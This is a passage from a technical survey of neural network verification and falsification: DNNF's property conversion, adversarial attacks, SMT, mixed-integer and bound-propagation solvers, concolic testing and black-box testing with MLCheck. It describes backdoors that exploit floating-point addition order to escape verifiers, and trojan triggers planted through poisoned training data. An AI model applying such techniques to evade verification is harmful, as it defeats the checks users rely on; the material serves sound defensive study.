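where z is the list of numbers that the attack controls. For the rescaled Fashion-MNIST pixels, which run from about −0.81 to 2.02, the weight is 2.83 and the bias is −0.81. An input with equal bounds gets a weight of zero, so it stays fixed whatever the attack does. That suits constraints like the one on named entities, where most of the input must not change at all.

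The suffix computes

$$h = \max(0,\ A v - b), \qquad S = \sum_j h_j$$

where v lists the network's outputs and inputs, and each row of A, with the matching entry of b, holds one inequality. A hidden neuron is zero if its inequality holds and positive if it fails. The last layer outputs S as the score for "no violation" and a constant 0 as the score for "violation".

Every problem then has the same property:

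$$\forall z \in [0,1]^n:\ S(z) > 0$$

The unit cube is also an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, centred at the point whose coordinates are all 0.5. The property is therefore local robustness, and adversarial attacks are designed to find violations of it.

### The DroNet rule, converted

With p for the collision probability and θ for the steering angle in degrees, the negated DroNet rule has two disjuncts:

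$$(x \in [0,1]^{40000} \wedge p \le 0.1 \wedge \theta < -5)\ \vee\ (x \in [0,1]^{40000} \wedge p \le 0.1 \wedge \theta > 5)$$

DNNF therefore builds two classifiers. Pixels already range from 0 to 1, so the prefix has weights of 1 and biases of 0 and leaves them unchanged. The prefix also handles the pixel bounds, which leaves two inequalities for each suffix.

For the disjunct "angle above 5", the comparison θ > 5 becomes −θ < −5. The suffix can only express ≤, so DNNF replaces −5 with the next lower number that the computer can store, about −5.0000005 in 32-bit arithmetic. Ignoring that tiny shift, the inequalities are p ≤ 0.1 and −θ ≤ −5, and the sum is

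$$S = \max(0,\ p-0.1) + \max(0,\ 5-\theta)$$

For a probability of 0.05 and an angle of 7, both terms are zero, so S is 0 and the picture is a violation. For a probability of 0.3 and an angle of 2, S is 0.2 + 3 = 3.2, so it is not. The other classifier has θ + 5 in place of 5 − θ. The sums for a few outputs are:

| Collision probability | Angle | S for "angle above 5" | S for "angle below −5" | Breaks the rule? |
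|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| 0.05 | −7 | 12 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.2 | 12.2 | No |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | No |

### Why the conversion is exact

Shriver and colleagues prove that the original network N satisfies its property φ if and only if every converted network satisfies its own:

$$N \models \varphi \iff M_i \models \varphi_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here ⊨ means "satisfies", and Mᵢ is the network built for disjunct i, with property φᵢ.

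Suppose an input x breaks the original rule. Then x makes at least one disjunct true and lies within that disjunct's bounds, so the prefix maps some point z of the unit cube to x. All the inequalities hold at x, so every hidden neuron in the suffix is zero and S is 0. The converted network therefore breaks its property at z.

Conversely, suppose S is 0 at some z. S is the sum of the hidden neurons, which are never negative, so each of them must be 0. All the inequalities then hold at the input x that the prefix computes from z, so the disjunct is true of x and x violates the original rule.

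The theorem depends on the step that replaces < with ≤. Real numbers have no largest number below −5, so in exact arithmetic the conversion would miss an angle that exceeds 5 by less than the shift. Shriver and colleagues assume a number format with gaps between consecutive values, such as floating point.

A violation gives both classes a score of 0, so software that settles ties in favour of the first class would miss it. When Shriver and colleagues ran a fuzzer on the converted networks, they set it to count ties as violations. Rounding in the prefix can also push an input slightly outside its bounds, so the tester should check each counterexample against the original formula. The 2026 verification competition allows no tolerance on inputs. Ladner and colleagues accept outputs that miss a constraint by up to 0.0001, but such a counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

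### The suffix as a constraint loss

Apart from the treatment of strict inequalities, S is the same quantity that DL2 would compute for the disjunct, the sum of the amounts by which the inequalities fail. DL2 keeps this sum outside the network, so a search has to be written specifically to use it. DNNF builds the sum into the network as ordinary weights and ReLUs, so any attack that accepts a classifier can lower it. DNNF's *Basic Usage* describes a single command that takes a property file and an ONNX network, with options for choosing one or more attacks and the number of starting points.

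DL2 translates "or" into a product, which is flat where DroNet steers straight. DNNF instead uses two sums, each of which has a constant slope with respect to θ until its condition on the angle holds, but this requires two searches instead of one.

Unmodified attacks bring their own loss, however. Many of them raise the cross-entropy of the current class, which for the scores S and 0 is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-S}\big)$$

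The slope of this function with respect to S has size 1/(1 + e^S), about 0.04 at S = 3.2 and two billionths at S = 20. Common ℓ∞ attacks use only the sign of each slope, so a tiny slope doesn't affect them until it rounds to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of "no violation" rounds to exactly 1 once S passes about 17, and the attack may then have no direction to follow. The choice of units matters here too, because an angle of −15 degrees gives S = 20 in the "angle above 5" problem, while the same angle in radians would keep S small.

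### What the experiments found

Shriver and colleagues tested six falsifiers on the converted problems. Five were attacks from cleverhans with default settings:

- the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step;
- the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small ones;
- PGD, which here also starts from random points;
- DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the network as linear and moves towards the nearest class boundary;
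- an attack based on the optimiser L-BFGS.

The sixth was TensorFuzz, a fuzzer that changes inputs at random. PGD could restart until its time ran out, while the other four attacks ran once. For comparison, the researchers ran the verifiers Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify. Each job had up to eight processor cores, 64 GB of memory and one hour.

There were five benchmarks. On three of them, the falsifiers and the verifiers found these numbers of violations:

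| Benchmark | Numbers per input | Problems | Falsifiers | Verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE, networks that steer a car from camera pictures | 30,000 | 100 | 82 | 33 |
| MNIST, global rules | 784 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| DroNet, global rules | 40,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The other two benchmarks were ACAS Xu and the pair of image classifiers with 291 equivalence properties. On ACAS Xu, Shriver and colleagues excluded the problems already known to have no violation, which left 37. The verifiers did well on these small networks, and Neurify was often faster than the falsifiers, but the falsifiers found three violations that the verifiers missed. Only the falsifiers could run on the pair of classifiers. PGD found the most violations, while BIM, DeepFool and TensorFuzz each falsified at least one property that no other tool did.

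The median time to find a violation, over all benchmarks and falsifiers, was 16 seconds. No single attack was best everywhere. On the DAVE networks, BIM found 74 violations, PGD 73 and FGSM 69, while all the falsifiers together found 82. Shriver and colleagues therefore recommend running several falsifiers at once and stopping when one finds a violation.

We learn little about the classifiers from the MNIST figures because nobody trained the networks to follow the rules being tested. Those rules require that, for every possible image, the scores for two given classes be closer to each other than either is to the score for a third. The DAVE rules are more realistic because they concern small changes to particular images.

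DAVE also provides the only direct test of network size. The researchers tried the same 50 properties on a network with 10,277 neurons and on one eight times as large, with 82,669. The median time to find a violation rose only from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds. However, the median covers only successful searches, and the mix of successful attacks changed. DeepFool found 44 violations on the small network and none on the large one, possibly because its default settings did not suit the larger network. The times also include a fixed period for converting the property, which may hide some of the growth.

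### Random search in five and 30,000 dimensions

TensorFuzz found more violations than any other falsifier on ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, and none on the DAVE networks, which have 30,000. Shriver and colleagues suggest that the larger input space is harder to cover at random.

A simple model shows how large the effect is. Suppose an output depends equally on n inputs, with slope w for each, and every input may change by up to ε. An attack that follows the gradient moves all of them in the helpful direction and changes the output by nwε. Random changes mostly cancel out. If they are uniform between −ε and ε, the standard deviation of the total is only

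$$w\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{n/3}$$

The attack's change is √(3n) times the standard deviation of the change from a random draw, where n is the number of inputs. For five inputs the ratio is about 3.9, and roughly one random draw in 40 produces at least half the attack's change. For 30,000 inputs the ratio is 300, so half the attack's change is 150 standard deviations, and in practice no random draw will reach it.

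*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that the competition's random-testing baseline, randgen, found 28 violations on ACAS Xu, where the best tools found 47. Randgen found only one on a set of CIFAR-10 image classifiers, where the best tool found 53. Sampling works better when earlier results guide it. On one ACAS Xu property, the algorithm in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) needed fewer than 100 samples for some networks. It needed about 70,000 for another, but still succeeded in 96 of 100 runs.

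Random search can work even when there are many inputs. TensorFuzz found violations of all 20 MNIST rules, which have 784 inputs, presumably because a large share of all possible pictures violate them.

### Architecture or size?

The DroNet result, ten violations against none, looks like evidence that verifiers can't cope with 475,000 neurons. But according to *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019), DroNet has three blocks with residual connections, which none of the four verifiers supported, so its size never came into play. The DAVE networks give a more mixed picture:

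| Network | Reluplex | Planet | ERAN | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small DAVE | Does not support convolutions | Out of time on all 50 | Finished, but proved nothing | 33 violations, out of time on 17 |
| Large DAVE | Does not support the structure | Out of time on all 50 | Out of time on 34 | Out of memory |
| DroNet | Does not support residual blocks | Same | Same | Same |
| Pair of classifiers | Does not support parallel paths | Same | Same | Same |

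Only the results for ERAN and Neurify on the small and large DAVE networks clearly show an effect of size. Planet had other troubles, including crashes on almost 20% of all problems. The version of ERAN in the study only attempted proofs, so it could not have found a violation on any network.

The architecture soon stopped being a barrier. One benchmark in the 2021 competition, held that summer, consisted of 72 local robustness properties of residual networks for CIFAR-10. Four verifiers could handle it, and α,β-CROWN proved 58 of the properties. These results don't show that any of the four could have tested the DroNet rule, because the larger of the benchmark's two networks had 14,436 ReLUs, far fewer than the number of neurons in DroNet, and the properties allowed changes of at most 2/255 per pixel, while the DroNet rule covers any picture.

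Results from the same competition also weaken the claim that falsifiers find more violations than verifiers do. DNNF found 55 violations, while ERAN and α,β-CROWN found 177 each. Part of the gap comes from benchmarks on which DNNF recorded no results, but on the five where it did, α,β-CROWN still found 132. DNNF came close on ACAS Xu, with 41 of 47 violations, but found only two on the CIFAR-10 classifiers where the best tool found 53.

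Bak and colleagues do not explain that last figure. The lack of a graphics processor can't be the whole reason, since VeriNet found 175 violations without one. Several of the leading verifiers included attacks by then. ERAN could run PGD before attempting a proof, and VeriNet used a gradient-guided local search. The experiments with DNNF had mostly compared attacks with tools that did not run any.

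### What the method cannot express

Every constraint must be linear, because each hidden neuron in the suffix computes one weighted sum. The theorem covers any input region that linear inequalities can describe. If the region is not a box, the prefix covers the smallest box around it and the suffix penalises points outside the region. The released program, however, handles only boxes.

The number of disjuncts can also grow quickly. For example, a property might require an old and a new classifier, each with ten classes, to always choose the same class. The two can disagree in 90 ways, so DNNF would need 90 networks, each with 18 comparisons in its suffix.

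The number of problems an attack must solve depends on whether an "or" is in the property's precondition or its postcondition. Fischer and colleagues' constraint requires the probability of each of 20 groups of CIFAR-100 classes to be near 0 or near 1. As a postcondition, it gives 20 problems, one per group, because an input violates it if any one group's probability is neither near 0 nor near 1. If it were a precondition, a violation would have to satisfy it for all 20 groups. Each group can do so in two ways, so there would be 2²⁰ problems, which would take 12 days at one second each.

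Like any falsifier, DNNF cannot prove that a rule holds, but the conversion can also be used for proofs because the theorem holds in both directions. In DNNV, Shriver and colleagues use the conversion to pass general properties to verifiers with narrow input formats, such as MIPVerify, which accepts only local robustness. For tools like Reluplex that check reachability, DNNV's *Property Reduction* gives a variant in which the final rule is that S must stay above zero.

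### Later tools

Developers can modify the attack instead of rewriting the network. The OVAL verifier's team adapted a standard attack to general properties for the 2021 competition, and DNNF's entry used a custom version of PGD instead of one from a library. The conversion is most useful to people who want to run many existing attacks without changing the attacks' code.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) applies this method to machines under software control. Its tool, FlexiFal, simulates the machine many times and trains a ReLU network to predict the machine's state from the starting state, the control signal and the time. DNNF then rewrites a rule such as "the machine never enters this unsafe region" so that adversarial attacks can search the network for a violation. FlexiFal replays each candidate on the real system or its simulator. If the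 violation does not occur there, the tool excludes that candidate and searches again.

Because time is one of the network's inputs, a rule about a whole period becomes a rule about a single run, with no need to chain together one copy of the network per time step. But the search is only as good as the trained network, and a failed search is even weaker evidence than usual about the machine. Kundu and colleagues also chose each network's architecture by how often the search succeeded on a fixed set of problems, so success rates on those problems may be too optimistic for new ones. Training the network takes a lot of computation, so they added a method based on decision trees that needs less.

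*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes attacks on rules about concepts people can name, such as "a red octagon is a stop sign". Methods from explainable AI extract these concepts from the network's internal activity. The paper sketches an argument that such attacks have a smaller space to search than ordinary ones.

Shriver used the conversion again in Agate, an early-stage tool entered in the 2026 competition. Agate merges all the disjuncts into one network instead of building a network for each. Such a network can output the smallest of the sums, which is zero exactly when at least one disjunct is true. Agate came last with a score of 0, and Ladner and colleagues count 955 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. A late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples contributed to this, so the score is a poor measure of how well merging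 the disjuncts works. Agate also runs a bound-based proof search alongside its attack, and 254 of its proofs counted as correct.

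## Solving the constraints symbolically, and what limits it

A symbolic solver treats the network and the negated rule as one system of equations and inequalities, while a gradient attack tests one input at a time.

### A network as a set of cases

A ReLU neuron is on when the number entering it is at least zero, and off otherwise. Once a solver has picked a state for every neuron, the network's output is a linear function of its input.

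Take a network with one input x between −1 and 2 and two neurons, a and b:

$$a=\max(0,\,x),\qquad b=\max(0,\,x-1),\qquad y=a-2b$$

The rule to check is that y never exceeds 1.2. There are four combinations of states:

| a | b | Inputs | Output y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| on | on | 1 to 2 | 2 − x | 1 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

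The last combination is impossible because x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1. Each of the others is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a weighted sum under linear inequalities, which standard software solves quickly. No case goes above 1.2, so the rule holds. If the limit were 0.9, the solver would return a counterexample such as x = 0.95.

With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network with its 300 ReLUs. Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the *Reluplex* solver (2017), showed that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) states the same result in terms of the number of hidden neurons. The result concerns the worst case, and practical solvers work by avoiding most of the combinations.

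### SMT solvers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a formula that mixes "and", "or" and arithmetic has a solution. Reluplex is an SMT solver for linear arithmetic with ReLUs. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, by temporarily allowing a neuron's output to differ from the ReLU of its input.

To look for an input that gives y > 1.2 in the network above, the solver might start from x = 0, a = 1.5 and b = 0. These values give y = 1.5, but a should be 0 when x = 0. Raising x to 1.5 makes a correct but b wrong, since b should now be 0.5. Setting b to 0.5 lowers y to 0.5, which is too small. When repairs like these keep failing, the solver splits on one neuron, treating its "on" and "off" cases as separate problems.

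As it runs, the solver derives bounds from the linear equations. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that these bounds often determine a neuron's state without a split, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) also reports that in many cases no split is necessary.

NeuralSAT, a current verifier, also keeps track of combinations of states that it has found to be impossible. When a solver of this kind finds that a can't be off while b is on, for example, it records a clause that forbids that combination and never tries it again.

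### Mixed-integer programs

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each neuron a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. If z is the number entering the neuron, h is its output, and z lies between l and u, the constraints are

$$h\ge z,\quad h\ge 0,\quad h\le u\,\delta,\quad h\le z-l(1-\delta),\quad \delta\in\{0,1\}$$

With δ = 0 they force h to be 0, and with δ = 1 they force h to equal z. An off-the-shelf optimiser can then search over the switches. A neuron is called stable if l is at least 0 or u is at most 0. Its state is then the same for every permitted input, so it needs no switch.

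The bounds l and u have to be tight. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per picture on a classifier of handwritten digits. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average rose to 4,598 seconds. Their full method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that fools a network.

### Bound propagation

Bounds alone can also prove a rule. The simplest reachability method, interval arithmetic, puts a between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so y lies between −2 and 2. This range is too loose to prove y ≤ 1.2 because the calculation combines a = 2 with b = 0, although a reaches 2 only at x = 2, where b is 1.

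Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. It encloses each undecided neuron between straight lines:

$$a\le \tfrac{2}{3}(x+1),\qquad b\ge s\,(x-1)\ \text{ for any slope } s \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Together these give

$$y\le \tfrac{2}{3}(x+1)-2s\,(x-1)$$

With s = 0 the right-hand side reaches 2, which is no better than the interval bound. With s = ⅓ the x terms cancel and the bound is 4/3. CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN, propagates lines like these through the network, and its α version uses gradient ascent to choose the slopes. But 4/3 is still above 1.2, and no other slope gives a tighter bound.

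PyRAT and CORA track how neurons depend on each other differently, using zonotopes, which represent each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Here x would be 0.5 + 1.5e, where e is one of these unknowns. The numbers entering a and b are then 0.5 + 1.5e and −0.5 + 1.5e. Subtracting the second from the first gives exactly 1, whereas intervals would allow any difference from −2 to 4.

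### Branch and bound

Branch and bound starts with bounds that are quick to compute and splits a problem only where those bounds fail to prove the rule. In the example, it could split on a. When a is off, x is at most 0, so b is also off and y is 0. When a is on, a equals x, and the bound on y becomes x − 2s(x − 1), which is 1 for s = ½. Both results are below 1.2, so these two subproblems are enough to prove the rule, and the solver doesn't need to split on b. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as an instance of the same scheme.

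A solver can split the input region instead. Halving every side of an ACAS Xu box gives 32 smaller boxes, but doing the same for DroNet's 40,000 pixels would give 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

Much of the recent progress comes from running many subproblems at once on graphics processors and discarding them earlier. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the bounds. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the tool's developers reported in 2025 that a new step for eliminating parts of subproblems could cut the running time for verifying Lyapunov functions by over half.

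### Why the input region matters more than the size

Tjeng and colleagues measured how verification time depends on the network. The rule was local robustness on handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.1:

| Network | Training method | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | Linear-program bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | Linear-program bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
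| Small convolutional | Adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Fully connected | Semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064. The real gap is larger, because the solver hit its 20-minute limit on about 16% of the small network's test pictures. The two middle rows show the same architecture trained in different ways. Solving time followed the number of undecided neurons much more closely than the total number of neurons. It also depended on how many rival classes the bounds could rule out in advance, and for the slowest network they ruled out none.

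A wider input region leaves more neurons undecided. Suppose a first-layer neuron adds up nine pixels with weights of 0.2 or −0.2. If every pixel may change by 1/255, the sum moves by at most 0.007, so the neuron is undecided only if it started within 0.007 of zero. If every pixel may take any value from 0 to 1, the sum ranges over 1.8, and few neurons have a large enough bias to stay on one side of zero. Loose bounds also compound across layers. In interval arithmetic, each further layer of such neurons can multiply the width of the range by 1.8, or by about 357 after ten layers.

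The DroNet rule covers every possible picture, so it is hard to verify even with a tool that supports all of DroNet's layers. A rule about small changes to one photograph would be far easier to verify on the same network.

Network size still affects solving time. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found that each linear program took longer as networks became wider or deeper. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), solving time rose with both the number of undecided neurons and the total number of variables, but some problems with few undecided neurons were also slow, and the paper does not establish why.

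### Concolic testing

A tester who only wants counterexamples doesn't have to cover every case. Concolic testing, a technique from software engineering, alternates between running a program on a concrete input and solving constraints to find an input that takes a different path. Sun and colleagues' tool DeepConcolic applies this technique to neural networks, where a path is the on/off pattern of all the neurons.

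The tester writes requirements in a fragment of quantified linear arithmetic over rationals. A formula starts with "there exists" or "for every" over one or two inputs. After that it may compare weighted sums of neuron values, combine the comparisons with "and" and "not", and count how many of them are true. The language can refer to any neuron before or after its ReLU, but it can't multiply two variables. The simplest set of requirements, neuron coverage, has one formula per hidden neuron:

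$$\exists x.\ \text{neuron } i \text{ in layer } k \text{ is on for } x$$

The tool then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on all the inputs collected so far, and pick the input and unmet requirement that are closest to matching.
2. Write a linear program that keeps every neuron in the earlier layers in its current state and flips the chosen neuron.
3. Solve it for the nearest such input, and add the result to the collection if it is close enough to a correctly classified example.

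Suppose the two-neuron network had a further neuron, c = max(0, a − 2b − 0.5), and the collection held x = −0.5 and x = 0.2. Neuron c receives −0.5 at x = −0.5 and −0.3 at x = 0.2, so the tool picks x = 0.2, which is closer to turning c on. There a is on and b is off. Keeping those states restricts x to between 0 and 1, and turning c on requires x ≥ 0.5, so the nearest solution is x = 0.5. Starting from x = −0.5 would have failed, because c always receives −0.5 when a and b are both off. Each linear program is easy to solve because it covers only one pattern of on and off neurons, but this also means it can miss solutions in other patterns.

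Sun and colleagues compared neuron coverage with that of DeepXplore, an earlier gradient-based tool, starting both from a single picture:

| Dataset | DeepConcolic, ℓ∞ distance | DeepConcolic, fewest pixels changed | DeepXplore, three modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.6% | 95.9% | 80.8–82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 98.6% | 77.6–83.3% |

DeepXplore finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a time limit of 12 hours. The results in the column for fewest pixels come from a global optimiser instead of linear programs, because the number of changed pixels is not linear.

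High coverage is weak evidence that a network is safe. In the two-neuron example, the single input x = 1.5 achieves full coverage by turning both neurons on, but testing it would not reveal that y exceeds 0.9 near x = 1. DeepConcolic checks for violations separately, by testing whether each new input gets the same class as the nearest correctly classified image. No coverage requirement reliably exposed mistakes. With neuron coverage and ℓ∞ distance, 13.9% of the generated inputs were adversarial on MNIST but only 0.8% on CIFAR-10. When the requirement was instead to push neurons past preset bounds, the shares were 0.2% on MNIST and 7.7% on CIFAR-10.

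The same language can also state a violation directly, such as two nearby inputs that break a Lipschitz bound. For these requirements DeepConcolic uses a search that needs no gradients. Around one MNIST picture, the largest ratio of output change to input change among a million random pairs was 3.23, and DeepConcolic reached 10.38. (The printed formula compares values at the input layer, presumably a slip for the output.)

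### Constraints and layers that current solvers accept

The mixed-integer encoding works only if the rule is built from linear inequalities using "and" and "or", and the network is made of piecewise linear layers. Such layers include convolutions, max pooling and residual connections, but not sigmoids, sines or products of two computed values.

Bound propagation can handle curves by enclosing them between lines. On the interval from 0 to 2, for example, the line 2x lies above x², with a maximum gap of 1. Splitting the interval at 1 and drawing a new line over each half reduces the maximum gap to ¼. α,β-CROWN uses similar splits for trigonometric functions, sigmoids and other nonlinear steps. One split makes a ReLU exactly linear on each side, but splitting a curve only reduces the error. Proving a rule that holds with almost no margin may therefore take a huge number of splits.

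The tools that Ladner and colleagues describe vary widely in what they support. Bright, a new verifier, accepts only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. PyRAT also handles softmax and recurrent networks. In 2026 its developers extended it to rules that involve several inputs or several networks, using zonotopes that record the relations between them. Four of the competition's 2026 benchmarks existed only in the new format, including one with nonlinear constraints for adaptive cruise control and one on monotonicity in ACAS Xu. Five of the 13 tools entered every benchmark. Of those four, CORA entered only the two based on ACAS Xu.

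More complex rules over inputs are still less common than more complex layers. Cordeiro and colleagues observed in 2025 that the precondition and postcondition are both usually linear.

### Attention

Transformers are harder to bound than convolutional networks. An attention layer scores each pair of positions by taking the dot product of two vectors that both depend on the input, then passes the scores through softmax. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies these dot products and the softmax as the main difficulties.

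Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solved part of the problem exactly. Suppose a verifier has an interval for each of K scores and needs the lowest value of a weighted sum of their softmax outputs. They proved that the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its interval, which leaves 2ᴷ candidates. They then proved that the scores with the lowest weights take their upper ends and the rest take their lower ends. Only how many scores take their upper ends is unknown, so there are K + 1 candidates. For 49 scores, that means 50 candidates instead of about 560 trillion.

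The tests used small attention models that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.03. For a model that cuts the picture into 16 patches, the method proved robustness for 77.8% of correctly classified pictures, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. For a model with 49 patches, it proved 92.5%, compared with 46.5%. With all ten digits and a change of 0.02, it proved only 12.9%, compared with 3.3%.

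The paper also proves that no method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals alone. A tighter bound has to use information about how the scores vary together, which the intervals don't capture. Branch and bound can recover some of that information, but in the paper's tests it took 268 to 395 seconds per problem, while the new method took less than a tenth of a second.

The transformers in these studies are tiny. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers also replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training.

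### Rounding

A property proved in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs, because computers have limited precision and the order of additions can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 from left to right, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once.

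Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They added neurons that compute sums like these to a digit classifier. Depending on the result, the neurons switch on a backdoor that changes the predicted class. One of their networks, run with the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% of test pictures correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

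They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration caught the backdoor in that network, but all ten missed two others, one that depended on switching between 32-bit and 64-bit precision and one that depended on a rare order of additions. The rare order never occurred in the eight environments tested, so missing that backdoor is a gap in the guarantee more than an observed danger. Six configurations also missed a backdoor that did activate on a graphics processor with another library.

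Somebody has to plant such a backdoor. In an ordinary network, rounding usually shifts the output very slightly, and a user can allow for that by proving a stricter limit, such as 4.9 degrees instead of 5. This margin does not protect a user whose network comes from an untrusted supplier, because a backdoor can change the output by any amount.

Szász and colleagues propose fixing the deployment environment so that the network always adds numbers in the same known order. A verifier that follows that order and rounds its bounds outwards then gives a valid proof for the deployed network. They know of no method that is sound when the order can vary, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

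Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. ESBMC, with its default treatment of mathematical functions, made no mistakes but solved only 162 and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 and wrongly reported a violation in 121. Verifying floating-point arithmetic is therefore possible, but it currently works for far fewer problems than verifying an idealised version.

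### What a proof adds to an attack

Complete verifiers can be used to measure how many vulnerable inputs an attack misses. For one of Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, projected gradient descent found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the test pictures. The verifier found them for 4.38% and proved the rest robust. For a similar classifier with changes of up to 0.4, the attack found adversarial examples for 39.22% of the pictures when the true figure was 48.98%, so it missed about a fifth of the vulnerable ones. The attack was most likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the permitted region. Verifying the 10,000 test pictures took around ten hours on eight processor cores, about as long as training the network on one graphics processor.

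Bounds without splitting take less computation but can badly understate robustness. On small digit classifiers, the largest certified ℓ∞ distance was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Many verifiers attack first but differ in what they do next. NNV tries a fixed number of samples, then loose reachability, then tighter versions, and finally the exact method where it can. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered in the 2026 competition, runs projected gradient descent followed by two rounds of CROWN bounds and never splits. It is meant partly to show which benchmarks no longer need anything more elaborate.

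The vision transformer benchmark excludes such easy problems. It leaves out every picture that an attack with 1,000 restarts could break and every picture that simple linear bounds could prove robust. The remaining 200 problems allow pixel changes of at most 1/255, and a verifier has 100 seconds on each to find a proof or a counterexample that the attack missed.

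## Testing from outputs alone, including language models

Gradient attacks and symbolic solvers need a network's weights. Testers often don't have them, because the model runs on another company's servers. Some models, such as decision trees, have no useful gradient. The same black-box test works on any of these models. The number of parameters matters only because it affects how long a query takes or how much it costs.

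Outputs alone don't directly show the tester which way to change an input. Without a backward pass, estimating DroNet's slopes takes an extra query for each pixel. If a model returns only a class, those queries are usually wasted, because a slight change to one pixel almost never changes the class and nearly every estimated slope is zero.

### MLCheck searches an imitation of the model

Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCheck*, recover some of that direction by training a simpler model to imitate the real one and searching the imitation with a solver. The imitation is called a surrogate. The user writes the property in Python, as assumptions about the inputs and an assertion about the outputs. The following specification requires that changing a person's sex, and nothing else, never changes a bank's decision:

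```
for j in range(f_size):
    if j != sex:
        Assume('x[j] == y[j]', j)
    else:
        Assume('x[j] != y[j]', j)
Assert('bank.predict(x) == bank.predict(y)')
```

Here f_size is the number of features. The loop Sharma and colleagues print for this property stops before the last feature, so it would also let the two people differ in that feature.

MLCheck then works as follows:

1. Query the real model on random inputs and train the surrogate on its answers. The surrogate is either a decision tree or a small ReLU network, by default with two hidden layers of ten neurons.
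2. Translate the surrogate and the negated property into one formula. The fairness property involves two people, so the formula contains two copies of the surrogate.
3. Run Z3, an SMT solver, to find a violation in the surrogate.
4. Query the real model on the same inputs. If they violate the property there too, add them to the results.
5. If the real model disagrees with the surrogate, add the inputs and the real answers to the training data. After collecting several of these, retrain the surrogate and return to step 2.

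Suppose the surrogate is a tree that accepts everyone who earns at least 30,000 and, among those who earn less, only men. Z3 might return a man and a woman who both earn 20,000 and differ only in sex. If the real model accepts only the man, the tool has found a violation. If the model refuses both, the pair shows that the tree's split on sex is wrong at that income.

Step 4 ensures that every reported violation is real, though errors in the surrogate can waste time. Sharma and colleagues accept some error and limit the surrogate's weights to three decimal places, which makes the formula easier for Z3 to solve. But if Z3 proves that the surrogate satisfies the property, the real model may still violate it on inputs where the two models' outputs differ.

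### What MLCheck found

The experiments covered 56 models trained on 24 datasets, with a limit of 1,000 samples per test. Sharma and colleagues compared MLCheck with two specialised fairness-testing tools, SG and AEQUITAS, on 12 models that predict income or credit risk. With the better of its two surrogates, MLCheck found the most violations on ten of them. For example, it found an average of 145 unfair pairs for a logistic regression model on credit data, while the specialised tools found about 63 each. Two of the ten wins were by default, because the other tools could not read the models. The paper's tables show two losses, although its text mentions only one.

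Another test concerned trojans, which attackers plant by adding doctored examples to the training data. The networks had learned to classify any picture with certain pixel values in one corner as, say, a 4. The property under test was that this trigger always works, so a violation is a picture on which it fails. The more doctored pictures in the training data, the rarer such failures should be. These are the average success rates over 16 combinations of trigger, target class and network, with 20 runs of each:

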